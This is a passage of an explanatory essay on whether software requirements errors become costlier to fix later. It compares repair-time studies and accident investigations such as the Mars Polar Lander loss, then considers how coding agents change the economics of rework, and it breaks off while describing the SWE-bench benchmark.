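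Repair time also varied with the kind of error. Contradictory requirements took an average of 29 hours to fix, missing ones 17, wrong ones 12 and ambiguous ones 11. Requirements that were hard to trace to their source took 4. If the late phases caught more of the difficult kinds, the average repair time would rise even if delay had no effect. Looking at wrong requirements alone is a partial check on this. Their average was 3 hours just after the requirements review, 9 in design review, 14 in system test and 33 in vehicle test. So a change in the mix of kinds doesn't fully explain the rise, although the first and last of these averages come from two errors each. The wrong requirements that survived until vehicle test may also have been harder to fix from the start.

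Some very small mistakes took a long time to repair. Seven of the errors that got past the reviews were a wrong sign or comparison symbol, such as "<" instead of ">", and these took an average of 8 hours each.

Bosch's reports are good evidence that requirements errors on this project took longer to fix the longer they were left, but the reports include no coding errors for comparison.

### Why the two studies disagree

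A requirements error found in system test took a median of 24 minutes to fix in the TSP projects and an average of 20 hours at Bosch, about 50 times as long. Even the phase with the shortest repairs in the Bosch table averaged more than three hours. The studies therefore differ in both how long a typical repair takes and how quickly repair time rises in later phases.

Part of the difference comes from comparing a median with an average. A few very long repairs can greatly raise an average without affecting the median. An average for the TSP projects would probably be higher than 24 minutes, since one repair in ten took more than two hours.

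The two groups also measured different errors. TSP teams logged and timed every error that got past its author. The Bosch data include repair hours only for errors that got past a formal review, and the review removed the trivial ones. For example, the requirements reviews caught all 85 errors that Langenfeld and colleagues traced to the wording of a requirement, and apart from the ambiguous ones, these were mostly cosmetic.

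If each of the 509 errors caught in the Bosch requirements review took 15 minutes to fix, which is a guess but close to the TSP median, a repair in vehicle test would take about 90 times as long as one in review, almost the traditional hundredfold. But much of that ratio would come from comparing awkward wording with faults in how the converter behaves. Any comparison of average repair times can produce a very large ratio in this way if the late errors differ in kind from the early ones.

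The groups also differed in what they counted as part of a repair. At Bosch a repair included everything that followed from the error, whereas Menzies and colleagues counted the time on the task in which the team removed the error. According to Jones and Nichols, some TSP plans contained separate placeholder tasks for fixing problems sent back from testing. If a team booked a long repair to one of these tasks but logged the defect against the test session, the time counted for that defect would leave out the repair. It isn't clear how often this happened, but it would make late repairs look quicker than they were.

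Finally, the products were different. Bosch's engineers were building hardware and software together, and the work of at least 30 of the 50 people depended directly on the system requirements. A typical TSP team had six people and finished in two months, so an error had less time to spread and could affect fewer people.

The repair times from NASA's Johnson Space Center may have been nearly flat partly because the defects were noncritical. The TSP logs also contain many minor defects, and Menzies and colleagues did not separate them from severe ones.

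Size alone does not seem to make the cost of changes rise steeply, since it rose only slowly on Royce's million-line missile defence system. Boehm credited the team's early work to remove risks in the architecture. The twofold gap that Royce found between design changes and later ones is close to the ratio between requirements and coding errors in the TSP system tests, but he counted changes, not errors. Elssamadisy and Schalliol, without giving figures that anyone can check, described a 50-person, three-year project where rework became more expensive as the software grew. That team used Extreme Programming, one of the methods meant to keep late changes cheap.

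### Repairs after release

The hundredfold figure usually refers to errors found after delivery, and neither study covers those. The TSP logs stop before delivery, and Bosch's converter was still six months from production when Langenfeld and colleagues wrote their paper. Menzies and colleagues reply that the traditional charts show steep increases well before delivery, so finding none is evidence against the charts. This is a fair point about the shape of Boehm's curve, but it doesn't rule out a jump at release, when a fix may have to reach thousands of customers.

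*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) offers some newer evidence about defects that survived release, although nobody timed the repairs. Its dataset pairs each of 212 software changes with a later change that fixed a defect. The median gap between the two was 88 days. The researchers rated 125 of the fixes as less than 15 minutes' work, 52 as between 15 minutes and an hour, and 35 as more than an hour. The original changes were larger jobs, with 88 rated at more than an hour.

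By these estimates, most fixes to released software needed little programming. The ratings reflect the amount of code, the complexity of the logic and the knowledge required, so they leave out the time spent finding the fault and getting the fix to users. They also leave out any harm the fault caused before it was fixed, such as three months of wrong refunds, and they don't distinguish requirements errors from coding errors.

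## Do the most serious software failures begin in the requirements?

Average repair times can hide a rare error that does enormous damage. Suppose a team fixes 1,000 errors in 20 minutes each and misses one that destroys a spacecraft. The average repair time is still 20 minutes, and the fatal error might have taken no longer to fix. Requirements errors could therefore be the costliest even if the logged repair times are accurate, either because each one tends to do more harm than a coding error or because most serious failures start with one.

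### Safety-related errors on two spacecraft

The classic source for the claim about harm is Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*. The paper examined errors that testers found during integration and system testing for Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. A 2017 blog summary with the same title reports that 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were classified as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

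Lutz concluded that the safety-related errors came mostly from mismatches between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work, and from misunderstandings of how the software connected to the rest of the system. The less dangerous errors tended to have other causes. Misunderstandings about connections are not always requirements errors, since a programmer can misread a correct description.

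The testers caught all 209 errors before launch, so none caused an accident, and "safety-related" is a judgement about what might have happened. The sample also excludes any coding error that a programmer had already removed in a code review or unit test, so the study can't be used to estimate the share of all dangerous mistakes that began in the requirements.

Some of the mismatches may also reflect things nobody knew when the requirements were written. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski argue that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

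### Slow repairs at AT&T

*Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports how common requirements errors were and how long repairs took. Perry and Stieg surveyed AT&T engineers about one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. Engineers had filed a report on each problem from the first tests onwards, and the person responsible for each report later said which stage of development the problem came from.

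Requirements accounted for 4.9% of the reports, design for 10.6% and coding for 18.2%. Most of the others were duplicates, problems with the testing itself, or complaints that turned out not to be faults. Of the reports about requirements, design or code, about 15% were about requirements.

Perry and Stieg describe the requirements problems as particularly expensive because testers found them so late, but did not collect their repair times. Their second survey covered only the design and coding faults. It asked how long each took to fix, including documentation and testing, and what the underlying cause was. Some engineers blamed a missing or ambiguous requirement, so the answers allow an indirect comparison.

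| Underlying cause | Share of design and coding faults | Took six days or more | Rough average (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requirements | 2.0% | 30% or 45% | 6.6 or 9.4 |
| Missing requirements | 5.4% | 30% | 7.0 |
| Missing design details | 25.2% | 27% | 6.5 |
| Lack of knowledge | 17.8% | 20% | 5.3 |
| Ambiguous design | 9.8% | 16% | 4.6 |
| No cause given | 20.5% | 14% | 4.1 |

The averages use Perry and Stieg's conversion, which treats their four answers (under a day, 1 to 5 days, 6 to 30 days, and over 30 days) as 1, 3, 15 and 30 days. The first row has two values because the paper seems to contain a misprint. Its percentages for ambiguous requirements add to 85% and don't match the score printed beside them. Changing the last two percentages from 24 and 6 to 35 and 10 would fix both problems and give the higher values. The table leaves out four other causes whose averages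 are between 3.4 and 5.9 days.

Perry and Stieg concluded that faults caused by requirements problems took the most effort to fix. The table supports this, but a fault caused by missing requirements took only half a day longer to fix than one caused by missing design details. Engineers blamed requirements for 7.4% of these faults, which works out to about a tenth of the total repair time, compared with about 30% for missing design details.

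Poor performance and problems allocating resources such as memory took the longest to fix. Both averaged about 14 days, but together they made up only 2.4% of the faults. Overly complex code and unexpected dependencies between parts of the system took the next longest. Across these four kinds of fault, engineers blamed requirements in about 8% of cases and missing design details in about a third. Wayne had used Perry's work to suggest that people could catch the most expensive bugs while working on requirements and models. The engineers' answers support this better for models than for requirements.

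These findings depend on engineers' memories of repairs finished one to nine months earlier. The engineers answered anonymously, and management did not allow anyone to check their answers. About 68% of the questionnaires came back. AT&T kept the number of faults secret, so it isn't clear how many repairs make up the 2% blamed on ambiguous requirements. Perry and Stieg say AT&T's internal cost data agreed with Boehm's, but they did not publish those data.

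### Do 56% of defects begin in requirements?

Bossavit, who traced the IBM course notes, also found poor support for the popular claim that 56% of all defects begin in requirements. The AT&T figures provide a check on the claim's plausibility for one large system.

Out of every 1,000 AT&T reports, 49 were about requirements and 288 about design or code. If we count the design and coding faults that engineers blamed on requirements as requirements faults, the split becomes roughly 70 to 267, and the requirements share of these reports rises from 15% to 21%. But AT&T tracked only problems found from testing onwards, and requirements errors have more time to be caught before then.

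To reach 56%, the team would have needed to catch about 270 more requirements errors before testing began, while catching no design or coding errors. Catching that many requirements errors early is possible, since it amounts to 79% of them and reviewers at Bosch caught 87% in requirements reviews. But it is hard to believe that the AT&T team caught no design or coding errors, because it held formal reviews of both designs and code before integrating the system. If early checks had caught the same proportion of every kind of error, the share would have stayed at 21%.

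A different project could still reach 56%, especially if it counts every correction to a requirements document as a defect. The percentage depends heavily on what people record and when they start. It also does not measure severity, since a spelling mistake in a document and a fatal omission each count as one defect.

The belief that requirements cause much of the trouble has support among people who build software. In the NaPiRE surveys ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), researchers ask practitioners in many countries which requirements problems they face and what those problems lead to. Incomplete or hidden requirements are among the most common complaints, and respondents often link them to project failure. But the surveys don't include coding errors as a rival explanation, so although they identify the requirements problems practitioners worry about, they can't establish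 whether those problems do more damage than bad code.

### Control-system incidents in Britain

The evidence looks quite different when the sample consists of accidents and dangerous failures. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs machinery and industrial plants. HSE published the results in a booklet, *Out of control*, and the second edition (2003) kept the 1995 analysis of the incidents unchanged.

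FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the percentage of incidents whose primary cause was in each stage of a system's life. A second trade report, *60% of control system accidents \`are waiting to happen\`*, gives the same figures. The counts here are calculated from those percentages.

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 15 | 44% |
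| Changes after the system entered service | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

In one dataset, specification errors caused three times as many incidents as design and implementation errors. At AT&T, however, design and coding faults outnumbered requirements faults by almost six to one or nearly four to one, depending on how the faults were counted.

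O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, opens with HSE's conclusion about specifications and describes a typical fault. A plant used its ordinary water supply for fighting fires, and an alarm sounded if the pressure dropped, so that staff could arrange another supply. Somebody shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm responded correctly to the pressure, but staff needed to know whether water was available. The requirement was too narrow, like the refund rule about the "Cancel" button.

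HSE's sample of 34 incidents is so small that, even if it were random, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. It probably wasn't random, since HSE describes the booklet as a way to raise awareness through case studies of preventable failures. Control systems also include sensors, valves and wiring, so the 15 specification incidents are not all software failures.

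### Why accident records contain so many requirements errors

Testing may explain part of the contrast with AT&T. Most tests check code against the specification, so they catch far more coding errors than requirements errors. The better a team is at this kind of testing, the larger the share of requirements errors among the problems that remain.

Suppose two teams each make 100 requirements errors and 900 coding errors, and reviews catch half of the requirements errors in both teams. The first team tests its code lightly and catches 80% of the coding errors, leaving 180 coding errors and 50 requirements errors. The second team builds safety equipment and catches 99% of the coding errors, leaving 9 coding errors and 50 requirements errors. Requirements errors make up 22% of the errors the first team misses and 85% of those the second misses, although both teams made the same number of each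 kind.

If every surviving error were equally likely to cause an accident, an investigator who studied only the second team's accidents would blame requirements for about 85% of them. Advice to focus on requirements would be useful to the second team, which has little left to gain from more code testing, but bad for the first team, whose remaining errors are mostly in the code. The 85% figure also wouldn't show that a requirements error is more dangerous than a coding error, because the two are equally dangerous in this example.

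The Voyager and Galileo errors that Lutz studied had also survived earlier checks. She compared the more dangerous errors with less dangerous ones from the same tests, which partly avoids the problem because both groups had passed those checks. Her comparison is therefore better evidence about severity than a simple count of accident causes.

### How the Mars Polar Lander was probably lost

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its landing on 3 December 1999. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the official investigation by a board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found a software fault that would have switched off the engines too early. It would have worked like this:

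1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander unfolded its three legs while still hanging from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The movement of unfolding could make a sensor give a brief false signal.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal lasting at least 20 milliseconds would always produce two such readings.
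3. The software stored this result as a flag meaning "touchdown". The false signal ended, but nothing cleared the flag.
4. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signal had gone by then, so the sensor passed.
5. The software was now allowed to act on a touchdown. It found the flag and shut down the engines, and the lander fell the remaining 40 metres, hitting the ground at roughly 50 miles per hour.

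Engineers knew that the sensors could give a false signal, which had appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. JPL thinks he would probably have known about the signal and could have told the programmers.

The requirements for the whole spacecraft included a partial safeguard, which barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the ground. Engineers later changed this height to 40 metres. The rule was meant to protect against faulty sensors and brief false signals, but it didn't mention either. It was the only requirement for the touchdown sensors that engineers left out of the software specification.

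A sensible requirement made the omission more dangerous. The software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions. The software was therefore already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

The resulting code arguably did what the software specification required. The specification called for a landing signal after two consecutive positive readings from any sensor that had passed its check, but it did not say that the readings had to come from below 40 metres. Testers working from the specification therefore had no reason to include a false signal at 1,500 metres. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that none of the test plans required a check that the software could withstand brief false signals.

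One test might have revealed the problem anyway. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.

Engineers found the fault by accident, and only after the loss. While testing the lander planned for 2001, an engineer pressed the button that simulated touchdown before he should have, and released it when he noticed his mistake. The engines still shut down later in the test. The fix was one line of code that reset the flag. Judged by repair time alone, this could have looked like one of the cheapest errors in the project.

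JPL could not confirm that the fault destroyed the lander, because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent. The board tested the 2001 lander's legs twice under Mars-like conditions, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to shut down the engines. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence for early shutdown "compelling" but adds that other causes remain possible.

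The same investigation found a serious software fault that did not come from the requirements. If the main radio receiver failed during the landing, the lander was supposed to switch to a backup after 24 hours without a command. But the code started that countdown only after the lander received a command through the failed receiver. A second mistake restarted the countdown each time the lander woke, and the lander was never awake for 24 hours at a stretch. The requirements were much like those of earlier missions, but reviews of the design and code missed both mistakes. JPL thought this fault was unlikely to have caused the loss, and a separate command sequence could have rescued the lander in some cases. But if the receiver had failed during the landing, a coding error could have ended the mission, just as the missing requirement could.

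### A requirement that was right for the previous rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up shortly after launch in 1996, had a requirements error of a different kind. Its navigation units reused software from Ariane 4, including a routine that kept running briefly after lift-off, which served a purpose on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The new rocket also gained sideways speed much faster, and one value became too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The main navigation unit and its backup both shut down because they ran the same software.

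The official inquiry, led by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the specification for the navigation units did not include Ariane 5's flight path. The programmers had left a value in the software unprotected after an analysis that was sound for Ariane 4. The software would have passed a test against the old requirements, but a test with the new rocket's flight path could have exposed the fault before launch.

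### Where investigators place the cause

Both losses could also be classified under other causes. For the Polar Lander, someone could blame the engineers who dropped the 40-metre rule, the programmers who never cleared the flag, the managers who did not repeat the leg test, or the sensor engineer's absence from the code review. Preventing any one of these failures might have saved the lander.

Press reports at the time emphasized different causes. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) focused on the missing code but also mentioned inadequate testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* blamed a software flaw and reported that NASA's failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%. In Flightglobal, Graham Warwick described the independent panel's findings about inexperienced managers and excessive risk. These accounts are compatible, because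 a project short of money is more likely to skip a second test, but someone counting primary causes would put each in a different category.

Requirements are especially easy to blame. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always write a sentence that would have prevented it if someone had included it in the specification, such as "The software shall clear the touchdown flag at 40 metres." An investigator could turn almost any coding error into a missing requirement the same way, including the faulty countdown for the backup receiver. A fairer test is whether a competent programmer could have been expected to get the code right from the specification as written. By that test, the countdown was a coding error. The touchdown flag is closer to a requirements error, because the programmers had neither the 40-metre rule nor any warning about the false signals.

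Industrial accidents raise the same problem. An article from SOE, a British society for operations engineers, describes a maintenance engineer who climbed into a machine he thought had stopped, when it was only pausing in its automatic cycle. An analyst could classify this as a maintenance failure or as a missing requirement for a signal that the machine was still running. HSE's sample is so small that reclassifying four of the 15 specification incidents would lower their share from 44% to 32%.

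## What makes a requirements error expensive to fix?

At Bosch, one contradiction between requirements took 86 hours to repair, while the fix for the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown fault was a single line of code. A requirements error can therefore be quick to fix even when people discover it very late. To see what makes the difference, it helps to add up the consequences of a late discovery:

cost = D + (n × c) + T + H

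Diagnosis, the work of tracing a symptom back to the mistake, takes D hours. Changing the n pieces of work that depend on the mistake, such as code, tests and manual pages, takes an average of c hours each. Retesting the software and releasing the corrected version take T hours. H is the harm the error did before anyone found it. Harm usually has to be counted in money or injuries, and studies of repair time leave it out.

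An online shop's specification might promise refunds within 40 days instead of 14. An analyst who notices the error the same day can correct it in five minutes. The hours below are invented examples of how long the repair might take six months after launch in two versions of the shop.

| Part of the repair | Deadline typed in 12 places, tests run by hand | Deadline stored once, tests automated |
|---|---|---|
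| Diagnosis | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Changes | 12 × 1 hour | 1 × 1 hour |
| Retesting and release | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 20 hours | 5 hours |

The late repair takes 240 times as long as the early one in the first version and 60 times as long in the second. Both ratios are large mainly because the early repair is so short. If the analyst had needed an hour to confirm the right deadline with the owner, the ratios would be 20 and 5.

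### Why requirements errors can raise every part

A coding error often causes a crash or a failed test, which gives the programmer somewhere to start looking. The 40-day rule causes neither, so the first sign of trouble is a customer's complaint. A clerk who checks the rule will find that the shop followed it. Nobody can diagnose the error until they suspect the rule itself and ask the owner.

The usual explanation for the high cost is that many other parts of a project depend on its requirements. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, argues that many later decisions in a project rest on a few early ones. Changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual. Most coding errors affect less of the project, although an error in a component that the whole system uses can affect just as much.

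Retesting takes longer because the old tests contain the same mistake. The shop's 40-day test passes whether or not the programmer has corrected the deadline, so someone has to write a new test to check the repair.

An error does more harm the longer it goes unfixed and the more people it affects. If the shop cancels ten orders a day and each late refund costs it $5 in lost business, six months of late refunds cost about $9,000, which is probably more than the cost of 20 hours of programming.

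Teams can reduce most of these costs. In short iterations, a team builds a small piece of software and shows it to the client every week or two, so less work depends on a mistake when the client first sees it. Automated tests can cut retesting from hours to minutes. If a team can release a correction the same afternoon, the harm also stops sooner, but none of these practices helps much once the software is on a spacecraft bound for Mars.

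### The case for early prevention

McConnell was replying to claims that late changes had become cheap, including those in a book by the programmer Kent Beck. He accepted that delivering software in small increments reduces the work that depends on a mistake. But code, tests and manuals depend on requirements however a team schedules its work, so he thought errors found late would still cost more to fix.

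For recent evidence, he cited Hughes Aircraft, where the average requirements error took 10 times as much effort to correct in system testing as during requirements analysis. That figure comes from the same 1998 report that Menzies and colleagues read as evidence that the effort need not rise exponentially. Both readings can be right, since the effort can end up 10 times higher without multiplying at every stage.

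McConnell suggested writing the user manual before the software, because users find a manual easier to check than a specification. In *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry describe a drawing program that a single developer built this way. She had planned two months for the requirements, but they took almost five because her customer, Berry, kept asking for changes until the manual reached its eleventh version. Design, programming and testing then took about four months instead of the seven she had allowed, and she finished on time, with an additional version for a second operating system.

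The extra three months on requirements saved roughly as much time later, at least compared with her plan. Nobody built the program a second time with a shorter requirements phase, so the apparent saving may only mean that the plan was too cautious. Berry had also used earlier prototypes and knew what he wanted, which many customers don't.

Kwan and Berry also reproduce a chart of 25 NASA projects. Overruns reached 165% of the budget when early study made up 4% of the development cost, and were as low as 20% when it made up 23%. Early study may have prevented expensive errors, but it may also have produced more realistic budgets, which would reduce overruns even if the projects cost the same.

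### Beck's 45-minute repair

A college professor taught Beck that the cost of a mistake rises from $1 in requirements to $100,000 in production. In *Extreme Programming*, Beck (2000) describes a repair that didn't follow this cost curve. He was working on a life insurance contract system that recorded money moving between accounts. The system allowed each side of a transaction to be split among several accounts, but he began to suspect that nobody used this option.

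1. At 5:00 he had the idea, and about five minutes later a database query confirmed it. Every transaction had exactly one account on each side.
2. He and a colleague changed how the software stored a transaction, but left the commands that other parts of the system used as they were. The system's 1,000 automated tests ran in ten minutes and all passed.
3. By 5:30 the users had logged off. The pair backed up the database and converted its 300,000 transactions, which took another ten minutes.
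4. At 5:45 they saved the changes and went home. The next morning's error log was clean.

Beck estimated that the same correction would have taken five minutes at the start of the project, two and a half years earlier. The correction therefore took about nine times as long, which he rounded to ten.

The error took little effort to fix. One query settled the diagnosis, the tests ran automatically, and an unused option had done no visible harm. Because the pair kept the old commands, they didn't have to change the rest of the system. But the 45 minutes don't include the second stage of their plan, which was to simplify those commands and change all the code that used them. That stage involved most of the dependent pieces.

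The error was also an easy kind to fix, because the requirement specified more than anyone needed. If the system had allowed only one account and the business had needed several, the old records might have lacked the information needed to fix it.

Beck said that teams could flatten the steep curve under certain conditions. He credited his team's tests, pair programming, changing the design in small steps, and a programming language that made such changes easy. His team also converted data two or three times a week, which made conversion routine. He had seen the method work on small and medium-sized business projects and didn't claim it would work on others. Agile Modeling's *Examining the Agile Cost of Change Curve* is sympathetic to Beck but notes that his evidence was anecdotal. The contrary evidence from the 50-person Extreme Programming project, where rework grew more expensive as the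 software grew, is also anecdotal.

Beck argued that if late changes are cheap, teams should put off decisions until they have to make them. By then they will know more about what the client needs, and some features will turn out to be unnecessary, as the split transactions did. This argument only works if the cost of change doesn't rise steeply during a project. Shore, in *AoAD2 Chapter*, quotes Beck's book as saying that a steep curve "makes XP impossible". Beck and McConnell would give a team the same advice if they agreed about what its late changes would cost.

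### When does a review pay for itself?

A team can estimate whether checking its requirements is worth the time. In an invented example, a specification has 100 requirements, 5 of which contain an error. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each requirement and catches 60% of the errors. The review takes 25 hours and finds 3 errors, or one per 8.3 hours. It saves time only if those errors would have taken, on average, over 8.3 hours longer to fix later than at review.

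The break-even saving per error does not depend on the size of the specification. It is the review time per requirement divided by the share of requirements in which the reviewer finds a fault, which here is 0.25 hours ÷ (0.05 × 0.6), or about 8.3 hours. Catching an error would have to save just over 2 hours if 20 requirements in 100 were faulty, and about 42 hours if only 1 in 100 were.

At Bosch, an error found in system test took about 16 hours longer to fix than one found just after the requirements review. At that rate, a 25-hour review that caught three errors would save about 48 hours of fixing. In the 171 projects, the difference between system test and requirements review was 11 minutes at the median, so the same review would save about half an hour. The mean saving, which matters more for a budget, was probably larger.

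Both calculations may misstate what a review would save. The Bosch hours come from errors that reviewers had missed, which may be harder to fix than the ones they catch. But preventing one serious failure could justify a great many reviews.

McConnell quotes a rule of thumb from Capers Jones, a writer on software costs, that each hour of early technical review saves three to ten hours of repair. To match that, the 25-hour review in the example would have to save 75 to 250 hours, or 25 to 83 hours for each error it found. Even at Bosch, early detection would not have saved that much on most errors. A team could reach Jones's figures more easily if its requirements contained many more errors or its reviewers worked faster.

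### Seven student teams

Researchers have to change how a team works to learn what would have happened to the same project if the team had looked for errors sooner, because comparing early and late errors can't show this. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt did so in 1982 with seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, and published the results in 1984. Each team had ten weeks to build the same program, an interactive tool for estimating software costs.

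According to Kwan and Berry, four teams had to write a requirements specification by week 3 and a design specification by week 6. The other three wrote neither, but had to demonstrate a working prototype in week 5. The instructors gave all the teams comments on what they produced. Afterwards Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt tried the finished programs and rated them from 0 to 10. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, report these averages:

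| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per team | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The prototyping teams worked about 45% fewer hours and wrote about 40% less code. Their programs did less and crashed more easily, but people found them easier to use. The four ratings added up to almost the same total for both groups.

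Both groups wrote about six lines an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time mainly by building less. Kwan and Berry report that specifying teams were quick to accept new features, since each only added a sentence to the document. The prototyping teams had a better idea of the work involved and added features only if they had time. Turning down a feature also leaves fewer parts of the system that a mistaken requirement can affect.

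Some of the difference in hours came from differences between the teams. The specifying teams had 11 members in total and the prototyping teams had 7. Per person, the gap in hours shrinks from about 45% to about 35%. The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, an average of 53 months against 36. With only seven teams, one unusually good programmer could have affected the result.

The task also suited prototypes because at least two-thirds of the code was for the user interface, which people can judge far better by trying it than by reading about it. Nobody counted requirements errors or timed their repair, so the experiment doesn't show how much either way of working reduced errors or the time spent fixing them.

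Mathiassen and colleagues combined the methods in 1990 by having two student teams in Denmark write specifications and build prototypes. Their programs scored 27 and 29 out of 40, compared with about 18 for both earlier groups. But these students had better computers and fewer other courses, and two of the three raters were their supervisors.

Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that specifying and prototyping can both work because, either way, the team is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it builds the real program. If they are right, making a rough first attempt may matter more than whether that attempt is a document or a prototype. The 1982 experiment couldn't test this, because every team made a first attempt of some kind.

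### Preventing errors at a Danish instrument maker

*Preventing Requirement Defects*, published by Lauesen and Vinter in 2001, reports a trial with professional developers. Vinter worked at Brüel & Kjær, a Danish maker of equipment for measuring sound and vibration. They started with about 800 defect reports on a finished product for locating sources of noise. They examined every fourth report and classified 107 of these 200 as requirement defects, meaning that the product worked as its programmers intended but did not suit its users or the software around it. This broad definition includes programmers' wrong guesses about things nobody had written down, and surprises in software bought from other companies.

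Lauesen and Vinter then listed 44 techniques for preventing such defects. With a third expert, they estimated the chance that each technique would have prevented each defect, and how many hours of handling and repair this would have saved. They estimated that preventing a defect would have saved 5 hours for 100 of the 107 defects, 25 hours for two and 50 hours for five. The average was 7.5 hours, slightly too little to justify the review in the invented example.

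Preventing every requirement defect in the whole product would have saved about 3,200 hours. Using all 44 techniques would have taken about 6,000 hours and still missed more than 40% of the defects. The best combination of four techniques would have prevented 37% of the defects and cut total development cost by 6%. Further techniques added very little.

False alarms also make prevention take longer. Lauesen and Vinter estimated that about 8 of the 84 problems predicted in an earlier inspection of the product's specification turned into reported defects. In most of the other cases, the requirement looked wrong or ambiguous, but the developers knew what it meant. At that rate, the 3 real errors in the invented review would come with about 28 false alarms. If each false alarm took 15 minutes to settle, the break-even point would rise from 8.3 to about 10.7 hours.

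The savings were small partly because the developers had never fixed many of the defects properly. For example, when users rotated a three-dimensional picture, the labels rotated too and could become unreadable. A proper repair would have been very expensive by then, so the developers showed the labels in a separate window. In a repair log, this would look like a cheap late fix, even though it left users with a worse product. Some of the short late repairs in other projects may also have been workarounds.

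Two teams then tried the more promising techniques on new products. They chose five, but that was too many to learn at once, so they used two. They watched potential users do their jobs, and they tested mock-ups with users before programming the screens.

One team was developing a portable sound meter. They learned that some customers would use it while climbing a chimney, with one arm stretched around the far side to take a reading. The planned design had no carrying strap, required the user to answer several questions on the screen before measuring, and showed the results upside down in that position. The team could revise a mock-up in a day or two, and completely changed its first design. Lauesen and Vinter compared the result with the company's previous portable meter:

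| | Previous meter | New meter |
|---|---|---|
| Months of developer time | 20 | 19 |
| New screens | 6 | 23 |
| Requirement defects per month of developer time | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Usability defects per month of developer time | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Usability defects per screen | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Usability defects per screen fell by about 70%, compared with the 18% Lauesen and Vinter had expected. But the total number of usability defects hardly changed, because the new meter had almost four times as many screens. They had also predicted a 3% saving in development time, but could not tell whether it had happened because the products were too different and the new one reused a lot of existing software.

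The estimates had left out the largest benefits. The developers said that the early work had settled their doubts about the requirements, and theirs was the company's first project to finish on time and without stress. The meter sold twice as many units as comparable products at twice the price. This is weak evidence for the techniques, because many things affect sales. But it shows how much an estimate based on repair hours can miss, because people who decide not to buy a product don't file defect reports about it.

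The other team also tested mock-ups, but a new project manager threw them out and designed the screens himself. That project ran late and well over budget. The change of manager alone could have caused this, so the project isn't much use as a comparison.

### When an agent does the rewriting

A coding agent mainly reduces the work of changing each dependent piece. In the example of the shop with the refund deadline in 12 places, if an agent cut the human work on each change from an hour to six minutes, the changes would take 1.2 hours instead of 12. The whole repair would take 9.2 hours instead of 20, because diagnosis, retesting and release would still take 8 hours.

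An agent might also shorten some of that work by searching the code quickly and writing new tests. But the code matches the specification, so searching it won't reveal that the owner wanted 14 days. People still have to connect the complaints to the rule and check that the agent changed the right 12 places and left unrelated 40-day periods alone. The $9,000 of harm stays the same unless people find the error sooner.

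Faster programming could also increase the number of pieces that depend on a mistake. If an agent makes each change ten times cheaper but has built ten times as much on the wrong requirement, the changes cost the same in total as before, and the reviewer has ten times as many to read.

Faster rework weakens the case for reviewing requirements but doesn't necessarily overturn it. In the invented example, catching the refund error early would still save about 9 hours, just above the 8.3 needed to break even. If the deadline were stored in one place, the late repair would take only 5 hours even without an agent, so the review would be worthwhile only if it also prevented enough harm.

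Agents could also reduce the work needed to prevent requirements errors. Lauesen and Vinter estimated that testing a working prototype with users would take 329 hours, including 245 to build 35 windows. They steered the teams towards mock-ups partly because developers who have spent that long on a prototype are reluctant to throw it away. If an agent cut the building time to a tenth, the whole exercise would take about 109 hours, because faster coding would not shorten the 84 hours needed to plan the tasks and watch people try them.

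## How often are people's instructions to coding agents faulty?

The value of checking instructions, like that of reviewing requirements, depends partly on how often they contain errors. No published study seems to have measured this rate directly in people's instructions to coding agents, but there is indirect evidence. OpenAI has audited the tasks in two popular tests of coding agents, and several research teams have counted corrections in recorded sessions.

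### Bug reports as instructions

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests coding agents on GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code from before the issue was fixed. Its changes must then pass tests that it never sees, which the project's developers wrote to check their own fix.

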